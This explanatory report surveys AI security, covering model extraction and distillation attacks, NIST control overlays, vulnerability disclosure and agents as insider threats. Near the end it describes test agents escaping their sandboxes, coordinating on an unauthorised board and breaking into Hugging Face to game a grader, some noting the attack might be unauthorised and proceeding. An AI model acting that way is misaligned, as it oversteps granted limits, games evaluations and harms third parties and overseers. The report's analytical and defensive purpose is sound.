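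Marshall and colleagues call this equation solving. It also works when a simple model returns a probability, because a standard formula converts it back into a score. As defences, they suggest rounding the model's outputs and rejecting inputs that do not look genuine. The second measure would stop the forger's artificial images, but 1,000 sufficiently varied real photographs would still give him enough equations to solve for the weights. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards another attack.

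Large neural networks are much harder to recover. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general. Those results concern whole models, and an attacker may still be able to recover part of one. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of commercial language models, along with the width of the models' internal representation, which had been secret.

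The principle comes from linear algebra. A language model might choose among 50,000 text fragments and have an internal representation of 2,000 numbers. Its final layer turns those numbers into 50,000 scores, one for each fragment, by mixing the same 2,000 columns of weights in different proportions. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only 2,000 independent ways. Someone who collects enough lists will find that, after about the 2,000th, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals the length of the internal representation. The collected lists also determine the final layer, except for a choice of coordinates that makes no difference to the output, but they don't reveal the earlier layers.

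This attack depends on detailed scores, which most customers never look at. Vassilev and colleagues list restrictions that make such attacks harder, including returning fewer probabilities and limiting customers' ability to raise or lower the probability of chosen words. These restrictions also take useful features away from honest developers.

Distillation needs only the answers. A developer trains one model on the output of another, using the same procedure as in ordinary training but with the other model's answers in place of the correct labels:

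minimise, over *v*, the average of *L*( *g*(*x*; *v*), *f*(*x*; *w*) )

Here *g* is the new model and *v* are its weights. The developer never learns *w*, and the new model may have a completely different design. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. The prompts focused on coding, tool use and reasoning. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces training material on how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself.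 During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and said that the six had extracted billions of text fragments from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. They also said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

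Both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and used its post to argue for export controls on chips. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the claims. The agencies also list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although they date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The scale of the copying and its contribution to the Chinese models are therefore less certain than the feasibility of large-scale distillation.

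### Distillation, scraping and account fraud

On the inheritance view, these campaigns look like web scraping through false accounts. Airlines and online shops have long dealt with competitors who collect their prices automatically. Much of the evidence fits this view. Anthropic describes resellers who spread traffic over networks of accounts and replace each one it bans, and it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and the details attached to requests. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs familiar to any fraud team, such as accounts that never go idle and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once. The agencies matched the campaigns to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but the methods missing from it seem to include the most familiar part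 of the scheme, the resale networks and pooled accounts.

Familiar controls have limits here, however. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, so a per-account cap would have to be very strict to stop a campaign of that size. Vassilev and colleagues had already warned that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits. Differential privacy would not help either, because it protects individual records in the training data, not the model.

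Some of the recommended remedies have no close counterpart in fraud prevention. The agencies advise AI companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, making them less useful as training data. Help Net Security's examples include shallower reasoning, inconsistent style and a silent switch to a weaker model. A shop could show a suspected scraper false prices, but it would not have to work out which features of a correct answer make it useful for training. Customers the AI company wrongly suspects would also get worse answers without knowing why.

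In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that early evidence suggested distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company uses standard measures, including bans and usage caps, alongside newer ones. It has restricted the movement of Claude's written reasoning between accounts and trained a two-stage classifier to recognise attempts to extract that reasoning. The measures also affect honest customers. Clubic reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, and that several developers have had to change their software.

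The headline figure needs careful reading because The Straits Times and Clubic both describe it as a reduction in reasoning data. Anthropic can hide Claude's reasoning but not its answers, which customers pay for. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. Those logs can train a competing model even though there may be no false identity or unusual traffic for a fraud team to find.

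Many copiers got access through account fraud, but that doesn't explain why access was enough to copy a model. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train a second model that handles questions nobody asked the first, whereas someone who scrapes a shop's prices gets only a list that goes out of date. Competitors have always imitated each other's software by studying how it behaves, but their programmers had to write the imitation themselves, and distillation automates much of that work.

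How much extraction matters depends on who owns the model. The insurer's support assistant runs on weights that anyone can download, so an attacker would gain little by extracting them. But a copy of its photo checker would let forgers test fake photos before submitting them. The insurer can make copying harder by hiding the checker's score from customers, who do not need it. A forger would then learn only whether each claim went to an investigator, and would need a policy and a plausible loss for every attempt.

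## The view that existing practice applies but must be extended

Hiding the photo checker's score is an old kind of control, since web developers have long tried to send customers only the data they need. But the insurer would see no reason to hide a harmless-looking number unless somebody there knew that a forger could use it to recover the model's weights. Supporters of the extension view expect most AI security to involve familiar controls that take knowledge of AI to apply. They would keep existing principles, risk assessments and lists of controls, and have specialists work out what each means for a learned model.

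### What industry told NIST

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked industry about threats to AI agents, taking comments until 9 March. In the summary of those comments, NIST AI 800-5, issued in May, Riggs and colleagues found wide support for adapting existing practice. They also found wide agreement that agents bring novel security threats and that worries about these threats were holding back adoption.

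Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, found much the same in their review of the filings, where the most common position was to extend existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, the manufacturer Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, all asked NIST to add material on agents to its current documents instead of writing a separate framework. The filers said agents differ from ordinary software because they may act differently on the same request, hold delegated authority, retain information from earlier sessions and carry out many steps at machine speed.

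These two positions are compatible if the threats are new in mechanism but not in remedy.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because of the way NIST framed its questions. It asked for "unique" threats, which assumed that some existed, so a respondent who disagreed would have had to reject the premise. NIST also encouraged the preference for existing frameworks by asking which current guidelines were most relevant, pointing to six of its own publications, and putting both questions on a shortlist of nine for respondents with little time. It did ask where existing practices might be unsuitable, which gave critics of the old frameworks a chance to object. But nobody had to choose between rival views, as they would in a well-designed survey.

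The consultation also covered only agents. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* attributed the distinct risks to combining a model's output with the functions of ordinary software. The insurer's support assistant, with its email tool, fits that description well. The photo checker falls outside the request, so the responses provide little evidence about whether existing practice can handle a forger's altered pictures.

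Many respondents had something to sell. Okta, an identity management company, wanted NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which registers domain names, proposed an agent naming service that relies on domain names. Elastic, which makes monitoring software, proposed a security centre that would learn how agents normally behave and isolate suspicious ones. These ideas may all be good, but a company that sells defences gains when customers believe a threat is new.

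Companies that would have to follow new rules have a different interest, which is to avoid them. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, told NIST that agents face risks unlike those of traditional software, but in the same filing warned against "overly prescriptive" regulation. The position that the threats are new but the old frameworks can handle them gives security companies a market and spares the other companies new regulation, so commercial interest alone could have produced much of this consensus.

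Some people with less at stake hold similar opinions. CSET, which sells no security products, also wanted existing practice extended. Mackoul (2026), in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the Computing Community Consortium, calls securing agents "fundamentally different" in many ways from earlier cybersecurity challenges. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the largest AI developers, accepts that agents add risks to those of the underlying models, which is unlikely to help its members sell their products. Commercial interest therefore doesn't fully explain the belief that agents bring some new threats. The preference for old frameworks is harder to assess from the filings, because it is a prediction about how well the adapted frameworks will work.

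NIST's guidance may matter more than its voluntary status suggests. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat it as a benchmark of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to write it into their requirements. They doubt that any one company could capture the process, because the filers sell such different things. But they worry that whichever design for agent identity NIST picks will become the default every other company has to build against.

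### Fitting old controls to a learned model

NIST's main catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, contains hundreds of entries on matters such as passwords, backups and supplier checks. Organisations choose from it according to how much damage a breach would do, and an overlay adjusts that choice for a particular kind of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued a draft outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which includes the insurer's photo checker. The outline's two worked examples are a model that predicts machine failures from sensor data and one that screens job applications.

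To write the overlay, NIST's staff start with the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, a leading source for the distinct-surface view. They search the existing catalogue for controls that would help against each attack, mark the ones an organisation should already have in place, and then tailor the selected controls to AI.

The table shows what happens to control RA-05, on scanning for vulnerabilities.

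| | In the general catalogue | In the draft AI overlay |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | Monitor and scan for vulnerabilities | The same |
| When to do it | At a frequency that the organisation chooses | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment |
| What to cover | The system and the applications it hosts | Also machine-learning frameworks, specialist libraries that change often, shifting computing resources and model files |

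If the insurer retrained its photo checker on this year's claims, the adapted control would require a new scan even though the code had not changed. That is a sensible change, and an IT department that tracks only software releases could easily miss the need to rescan. But a scanner looks for known faults, such as an outdated library or code hidden in a model file, and would not detect that changing each patch of a photograph by 0.01 fools the checker.

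The insurer would need a different control for that. The outline adapts SA-15(01), a control on quality metrics, so that developers set benchmarks for a model's resilience against known attacks and do not deploy a model that fails them. The insurer could attack its own checker with altered photographs and refuse to release a version that accepted too many of them. The organisation chooses the threshold, so the insurer could decide how much evasion to accept.

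Least privilege changes less. The general catalogue applies it to users and to processes that act for them. The overlay extends it to models, training pipelines and AI agents, and suggests giving each its own identity instead of using shared accounts. The program that retrains the photo checker could then read claim photographs but not customers' bank details.

In an outline, NIST worked through eleven sample controls in detail. It wrote new explanations for all eleven and filled in a blank in one, but did not change any control's basic requirement. Six of the eleven are outside the set that the catalogue prescribes for moderate-impact systems, so part of the extension is using more of the catalogue's existing controls. NIST also asked reviewers whether it should add controls that the catalogue lacks.

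Some of the adaptations seem to fit AI systems poorly. For SI-03(08), which deals with unauthorised commands, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as developers check for SQL injection. This is reasonable when a command has a recognisable form, but a prompt injection may not have one. NIST plans separate overlays for generative AI, for agents and for AI developers.

The overlays are running late. NIST had planned to release the first full drafts by the third quarter of the US government's 2026 fiscal year, a quarter that ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft. (A presidential order in September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) On 9 November,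 NIST (2026) also released a draft successor to the taxonomy underlying the overlays. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents, and comments are due by 18 December.

### A profile for managers

The Cyber AI Profile works at a more general level. Many organisations plan their security with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) add considerations for AI to these outcomes. They also give each group of outcomes a priority from 1 to 3, as Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains. Only one of the profile's three focus areas is securing AI systems. The other two are using AI for defence and protecting against attackers who use AI.

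NIST has written similar profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, so it is treating AI much like another industry with its own peculiarities. It published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to release an initial public draft before the end of 2026.

### How far the old practice can stretch

Incident response is a harder case. NIST's guide, SP 800-61, explains how to detect, contain and recover from an attack. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop for more than 400 people on incidents involving AI, and its report in November said that the traditional stages of response "may fracture or be incomplete" for such incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

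ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* gives some of the reasons. Network monitoring may miss a prompt injection. Responders usually isolate an infected computer, but an agent may have access to several connected services, and isolating one machine does not revoke that access. Responders may also be unable to reproduce the incident. If the insurer's assistant emails a claim file to the wrong person, an investigator might run the same letter through it ten times and see nothing unusual.

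NIST intends to update SP 800-61 instead of replacing it. The update may have one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part would cover harm that an agent causes without any attacker. Anthropic argues in its filing to CAISI that existing definitions of an incident fit such harm poorly.

In October, NIST set out ten design principles for agent identity that build on the standards organisations already use for people and software, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports. Each agent would have its own identity, minimal, temporary and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. Blocking a confused-deputy attack takes several of these measures together. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

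This makes the extension view hard to refute. Its supporters can call a change an extension whether NIST adds a sentence to an old control or writes a second volume for a kind of incident the first never considered. The label is informative only when somebody says how much has to change. On the evidence so far, access rules need modest changes, vulnerability scanning needs an additional test for the model itself, and incident response may need new methods under the old headings.

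### How AI companies handle reported flaws

Vulnerability disclosure is a more practical test of this view, because companies have had to decide how to handle real reports. In ordinary IT, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately. The vendor confirms and fixes it, then publishes an advisory, often with a CVE identifier and a severity score, and customers install the fix. Many vendors pay for useful reports through bug bounties.

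Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh examined how far AI vendors had adapted this routine. They took 264 companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner, searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the wider web for each one's disclosure policy, and found 168 documents. Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers sorted the relevant passages by theme, and two of them checked their agreement on a sample. The team also traced how these policies had changed since 2018.

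The researchers could find no way to report a vulnerability to 96 vendors, or 36%, not even a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. The first figure mostly reflects neglect of ordinary practice. Piao and colleagues suspect that many of these companies are young and have put growth ahead of security processes.

The second figure is harder to interpret because a company may leave AI out if it thinks its general policy already covers it. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, did not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, yet the company had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code. Another 49 vendors that did not mention AI took reports through outside platforms. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd had already partly extended existing practice for these vendors by adding OWASP's list of language-model risks to their categories.

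The next table shows how the policies treated particular flaws. The counts are small, so one policy more or fewer would noticeably change most of the percentages.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
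| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors seem to be applying the old test of whether an attacker can harm somebody else. Google excludes jailbreaking partly because it affects only the user's own session, while one policy accepts model flaws only when the output changes a victim's account or data. By that test, a customer who persuades the insurer's assistant to write an abusive poem has nothing to report, whereas a repair firm whose letter extracts a stranger's claim file has found a serious vulnerability. Much of the difference between 71% and 27% can be explained without a theory of how models work.

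The old test does not explain every exclusion. Google also said that complete mitigation of jailbreaking might be infeasible. OpenAI said that model safety problems were poorly suited to bug bounties because nobody could fix them directly, and sent such reports to a separate channel. Anthropic, by contrast, ran a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. The companies disagreed about whether to pay for reports of flaws they could reduce but not remove.

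Most vendors whose bug bounties cover AI have kept their existing rates. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other software. Nine paid more than for most comparable flaws and four paid less, but none paid more for an AI flaw than its top rate for a conventional vulnerability.

It can also be unclear who should receive a report. If a researcher tricks the insurer's assistant, the fault may lie in the insurer's application, the open model or the way the two fit together. About 48% of model providers addressed AI in their disclosure policies, compared with 17% of other vendors, so the application vendor is often less prepared than the model provider. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either pass such reports on or disclose whose model they use. Software companies already face this problem with faulty code libraries, but their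 customers can usually find out which version of a library a product contains.

### Comparing the policies with 320 incidents

Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, to check whether vendors were worrying about the right things. Among entries up to December 2024, they linked 320 to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these incidents, system failures or limitations for 25%, and misinformation for 15%. Model theft and adversarial examples, which Amazon, Meta and Microsoft addressed in some detail, accounted for less than 10%.

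The researchers found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation together made up 41% of incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them. The researchers do not recommend that all vendors accept such reports, and suggest tracking these problems separately.

The comparison is weak evidence about attacks. The database depends on journalists and the public, who are more likely to notice a chatbot's false claim than a copied model, and companies can fix technical flaws quietly. Many of the incidents also had no attacker. If a model insults a customer who asked an ordinary question, the vendor has a serious problem, but a security team might reasonably say that it isn't their responsibility.

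### Identifiers, severity scores and patches

A CVE identifier lets everyone who uses a product refer to the same flaw and check whether they have it. This works when the flaw belongs to a particular product and version, and is most useful to customers who run their own copies. It works less well for the insurer's photo checker, which only the insurer uses, and, as NVIDIA argues, for weaknesses common to machine learning systems as a class.

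| Flaw | CVE identifier | Severity score | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program that loads the weights runs code hidden in a model file | Fits | Fits | Install the new version |
| A letter makes the assistant email a claim file to a stranger | Fits if other organisations use the same product | Depends on the tools and data the assistant can reach | Restrict the tool, though the model may still follow the letter |
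| The downloaded weights contain a backdoor | Fits, because users can identify the file | Depends on what each user does with the model | Replace the weights and repeat any further training |
| A customer persuades the assistant to write abuse | Fits poorly | Fits poorly, because no data or service need suffer | Retraining or a filter can make it rarer |
| A forger's altered photograph passes the checker | Fits poorly, because nobody else runs this model | Usable inside the company | Retraining can make it harder |

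Some respondents to CAISI, including Lockheed Martin, wanted a database like CVE for AI vulnerabilities. A small one already exists, the AI Vulnerability Database, an open project to which anyone can contribute. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in it. All 40 vulnerabilities dated from 2022 or 2023, whereas CVE gains tens of thousands of entries a year. One of the reports describes a model that judged the sentiment of a neutral sentence about where a film was made differently depending on the country named, such as India or Iraq. This is a real fault, but it involves no attacker, and a catalogue that accepts every fault of this kind would be much less useful for deciding what to patch urgently.

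Severity is also hard to score. The usual system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates each flaw from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker reaches it, how hard the attack is, what access the attack requires, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a flaw in a model, the damage depends on what the customer has connected to the model. Susceptibility to a malicious letter is a nuisance in an assistant that only summarises documents, but it allows a serious breach in one that can send email. Vendors of code libraries have long had this problem, and they are usually advised to score a reasonable worst case. That advice is less helpful for a general-purpose model, because its worst case might be almost anything.

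The scoring system also has no field for how often an attack succeeds. In its current version, an assessor can record, but only as a yes or no, that an attack may need several attempts. Some vendors have added their own methods. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI and that Google assessed probability as well as impact.

Probability matters for patching too. Suppose a malicious letter works with probability *p* and an attacker sends *n* letters whose results are independent. The chance that at least one works is:

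1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the insurer retrains its model and cuts *p* from 20% to 2%, a single letter is ten times less likely to succeed, but an attacker who sends 200 letters still has about a 98% chance that at least one will. Fixing an ordinary flaw, such as the missing check on claim numbers, cuts *p* to zero, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker.

It is also harder to confirm that a fix has worked. If 100 test letters all fail, the attack's true success rate could still be about 3%, since at that rate 100 straight failures would occur roughly one time in twenty. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 straight failures. Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of letter the testers thought of. Low success rates also make flaws harder to report. Five vendors in the Edinburgh study excluded AI flaws that a researcher could not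 reproduce reliably, although a patient attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the flaw, so each model patch requires tests of the whole assistant. If the insurer has trained the downloaded model further on its own documents, it must repeat that training on the corrected version. The routine of report, fix and update therefore still works for the ordinary parts of the system and helps with the components around the model, but a patch to the model itself usually only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

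### Law and standards

EU law takes a similar approach. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist unauthorised people who try to exploit their vulnerabilities, a duty that could apply to any software. The article also lists "AI specific vulnerabilities": data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to these. The list does not name prompt injection, though a lawyer could argue that it counts as an input designed to make the model err.

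Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The insurer's support assistant and photo checker would probably fall outside it, so Article 15 might not apply to the two systems that attackers are most likely to target.

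The European standards body ETSI goes into more detail in EN 304 223, a voluntary baseline security standard for AI models and systems. It grew out of a British government code of practice and sets out 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of data and models. Most, including secure infrastructure, supply-chain checks and monitoring, would be familiar to any security team. Others are specific to AI, such as keeping records of training data and prompts.

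Its rules on updates reflect the difficulty with patching. Developers must supply security patches where possible and have contingency plans for when they cannot. They should also treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. The insurer's contingency plan might be to switch off the email tool and send every claim photograph to an investigator until a safer model is available.

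## The view that the agent itself belongs in the threat model

Most of the dangers described so far start with an attacker, such as a forger with an altered photograph or a repair firm with a malicious letter. Those who see the agent itself as a source of danger argue that threat models should also cover honest requests that an agent carries out in a harmful way.

Anthropic argued in its March 2026 filing to CAISI that the agent itself belongs in the threat model. According to Anthropic, NIST's guidance on securing AI covers outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse it, but has no category for an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still does damage. Anthropic argued that ordinary software rarely needed such a category because it does not pursue objectives.

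### Three harms without an attacker

The filing gives three examples:

- A user tells an agent to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user wanted to delete only that person's emails from last month, but the agent deletes everything in either group.
- An agent has no access to email but can edit a calendar. It gets a message to someone by writing it into the description of a one-to-one meeting.
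- An agent has no access to the human resources system. It works out what employees earn from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

The email example is the weakest, because the agent did exactly what the instruction literally asked. A human assistant might have done the same. In the other two, the agent finds a route that nobody had thought to block. Anthropic says that the ability to find such routes also makes agents useful, and that whether a route is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent cannot see. For example, a user who had forgotten to grant email access might be grateful for the calendar message.

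According to the filing, the standard US definition of a cybersecurity incident comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, and NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61, relies on it. The definition covers events that jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". In all three examples the agent arguably had authority, since someone had granted the access it used. Two of them also fail the requirement that confidentiality, integrity or availability be jeopardised. The agent that inferred the salaries read only documents it was allowed to read, and the calendar message neither exposed nor damaged any data. The agent that deleted the emails did destroy data, but it was acting on their owner's instruction.

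But the filing quotes only part of the Act's definition, which also counts violations of security policies and acceptable use policies as incidents. An employer could therefore treat the calendar message as an incident if it had forbidden its agents to contact staff by any route, but would find that harder if it had merely left out the email tool.

Anthropic finds the same gap in other NIST publications. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues leaves out failures that arise from design flaws, NIST's guidance on misuse leaves out accidents, and all seven sample incidents in SP 800-61 begin with "an attacker". Anthropic calls each of these limits reasonable on its own. It asks NIST to develop shared terms for such failures, and accepts that no definition could settle every case in advance.

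Anthropic sells agents that write code and browse the web, so it has an interest in how people describe agents' failures. Customers may be slower to call an agent defective if they see a mass deletion as a new kind of event in which nothing malfunctioned. But it is poor advertising for a company to tell a government that its product can do harm while working properly. Some people who don't sell agents go further. Mallah's *NIST RFI Response* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation, describes agents as a "synthetic insider threat" that could pursue the wrong objectives from inside an organisation, using access the organisation had legitimately given them.

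### Insiders, accidents and excessive permissions

Sceptics can reply that organisations already know how to deal with authorised people who cause harm. Insider-threat programmes watch for employees who abuse their access, accident and reliability engineers plan for harm that nobody intended, and access control limits what anyone can do. The table shows how each practice applies to the filing's examples.

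| Example | Insider-threat programme | Accident and reliability engineering | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted emails | A sudden mass deletion might raise an alarm, probably too late | Backups and a delay before permanent deletion solve most of the problem | A cap on deletions would limit the loss |
| Calendar message | Works only if somebody monitors calendar entries | Testing helps if the testers think of this route | Removing the right to edit entries works, but also removes the agent's usefulness |
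| Inferred salaries | Unusual reading across many folders might attract attention | Little help afterwards, because nobody can undo a disclosure | Moving the offer letters helps, but the budgets may be enough |

Accident engineering deals well with cases like the deleted emails, because its practitioners are used to disasters in which every part worked as designed. Such failures are new only to security teams. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a filing from the think tank Center for a New American Security, lists reversibility among ten factors that determine an agent's security. If an email program keeps deleted messages for a month, a mistaken deletion is only an inconvenience, whether an agent or a person made it. Asking the user to confirm each action is less dependable. Anthropic warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who face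 hundreds of approval requests start clicking through them.

The calendar message also has a precedent. Since the 1970s, security researchers have studied covert channels, which pass information through parts of a system not meant for communication. The standard response is to close the channel or limit how much information it can carry. But in the classic cases a spy or a dishonest programmer set up the channel on purpose, whereas a helpful agent may find one while doing an ordinary task. Access rules also list actions, such as editing a calendar, while the employer may care about an outcome, such as nobody receiving messages from the agent. It is difficult to list every action that must be forbidden to ensure that outcome when the agent can find routes the employer has not considered.

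Statistical agencies have long guarded against the kind of inference in the salary example, because several tables that are harmless separately can together reveal one person's income. If a team's pay budget rises from £400,000 to £460,000 in the year one person joins, and the company publicly announces that nobody else got a rise, then the newcomer earns £60,000. A curious employee could work this out too, but few would do it for the whole company, whereas an agent can do it in minutes as a step in some other task.

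Leaving offer letters in shared storage, though, is the old mistake of granting too much access. Similarly, Mallah says many agent products hold broad credentials that never expire, which he calls a basic design failure. Anthropic recommends narrower permissions within each tool, so that an agent that needs to read some emails cannot read them all.

The comparison with insiders is less helpful in these examples, since none of the agents had turned against its employer. Insider-threat staff look for motives such as debt or a grievance, and rely partly on the threat of dismissal or prosecution, which has no obvious equivalent for an agent. Mallah adds that an agent has no social life in which colleagues might notice a change, and that a capable one could in principle work out how its employer monitors it. Employers also have some advantages with agents, since they can record everything an agent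 does, read much of its written reasoning and test it a thousand times before giving it any access.

The sceptics can therefore point to a useful control for each example, though the controls for the calendar and the salaries are only partial. But those controls belong to several departments, and a security team that asks only how an attacker might get in may never request them. Hayum and colleagues accept that many of the underlying questions "are not new", but say that organisations must now trust a system's judgement as well as its execution.

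Adding the agent to the threat model would change little in practice for the insurer. Suppose a clerk asks the staff assistant to send a repair firm everything it needs for a quote, and the assistant attaches the whole claim file, including the customer's bank details. Nobody has attacked anything, and the assistant has permission to email outsiders. If the insurer's threat model included the agent, the insurer would have reason to keep bank details out of the files that the assistant can attach.

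### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In 2026, AI developers' own agents entered other organisations' systems. The largest case began when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and, in most tests, apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, where they took control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

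Much of this was conventional. The agents used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and the software flaws they exploited were of familiar kinds, though some were previously unknown. They also passed through Modal, a cloud platform, where a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet, according to Modal's technology chief (quoted in Willison 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance, a mistake that organisations without any AI also make.

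The number of intruders and their coordination were much less familiar. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

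Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but gave them free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report identifies. Their counts are approximate because there was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it.

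The motive was also odd, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had worked out the hidden codes by a shortcut but expected the automatic grader to reject codes obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the codes were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

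A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents still went beyond the limits of their task. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack might be unauthorised and went ahead anyway. When one agent paused over this question, another told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training rewarded this. Better passwords would have made the intrusion harder but would not have changed what the model had learned to do. After the incident, METR called for independent investigations of misbehaving agents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's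 planned fixes would address the cause.

### Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of those runs. The earliest incidents occurred in April, the month after the filing to CAISI.

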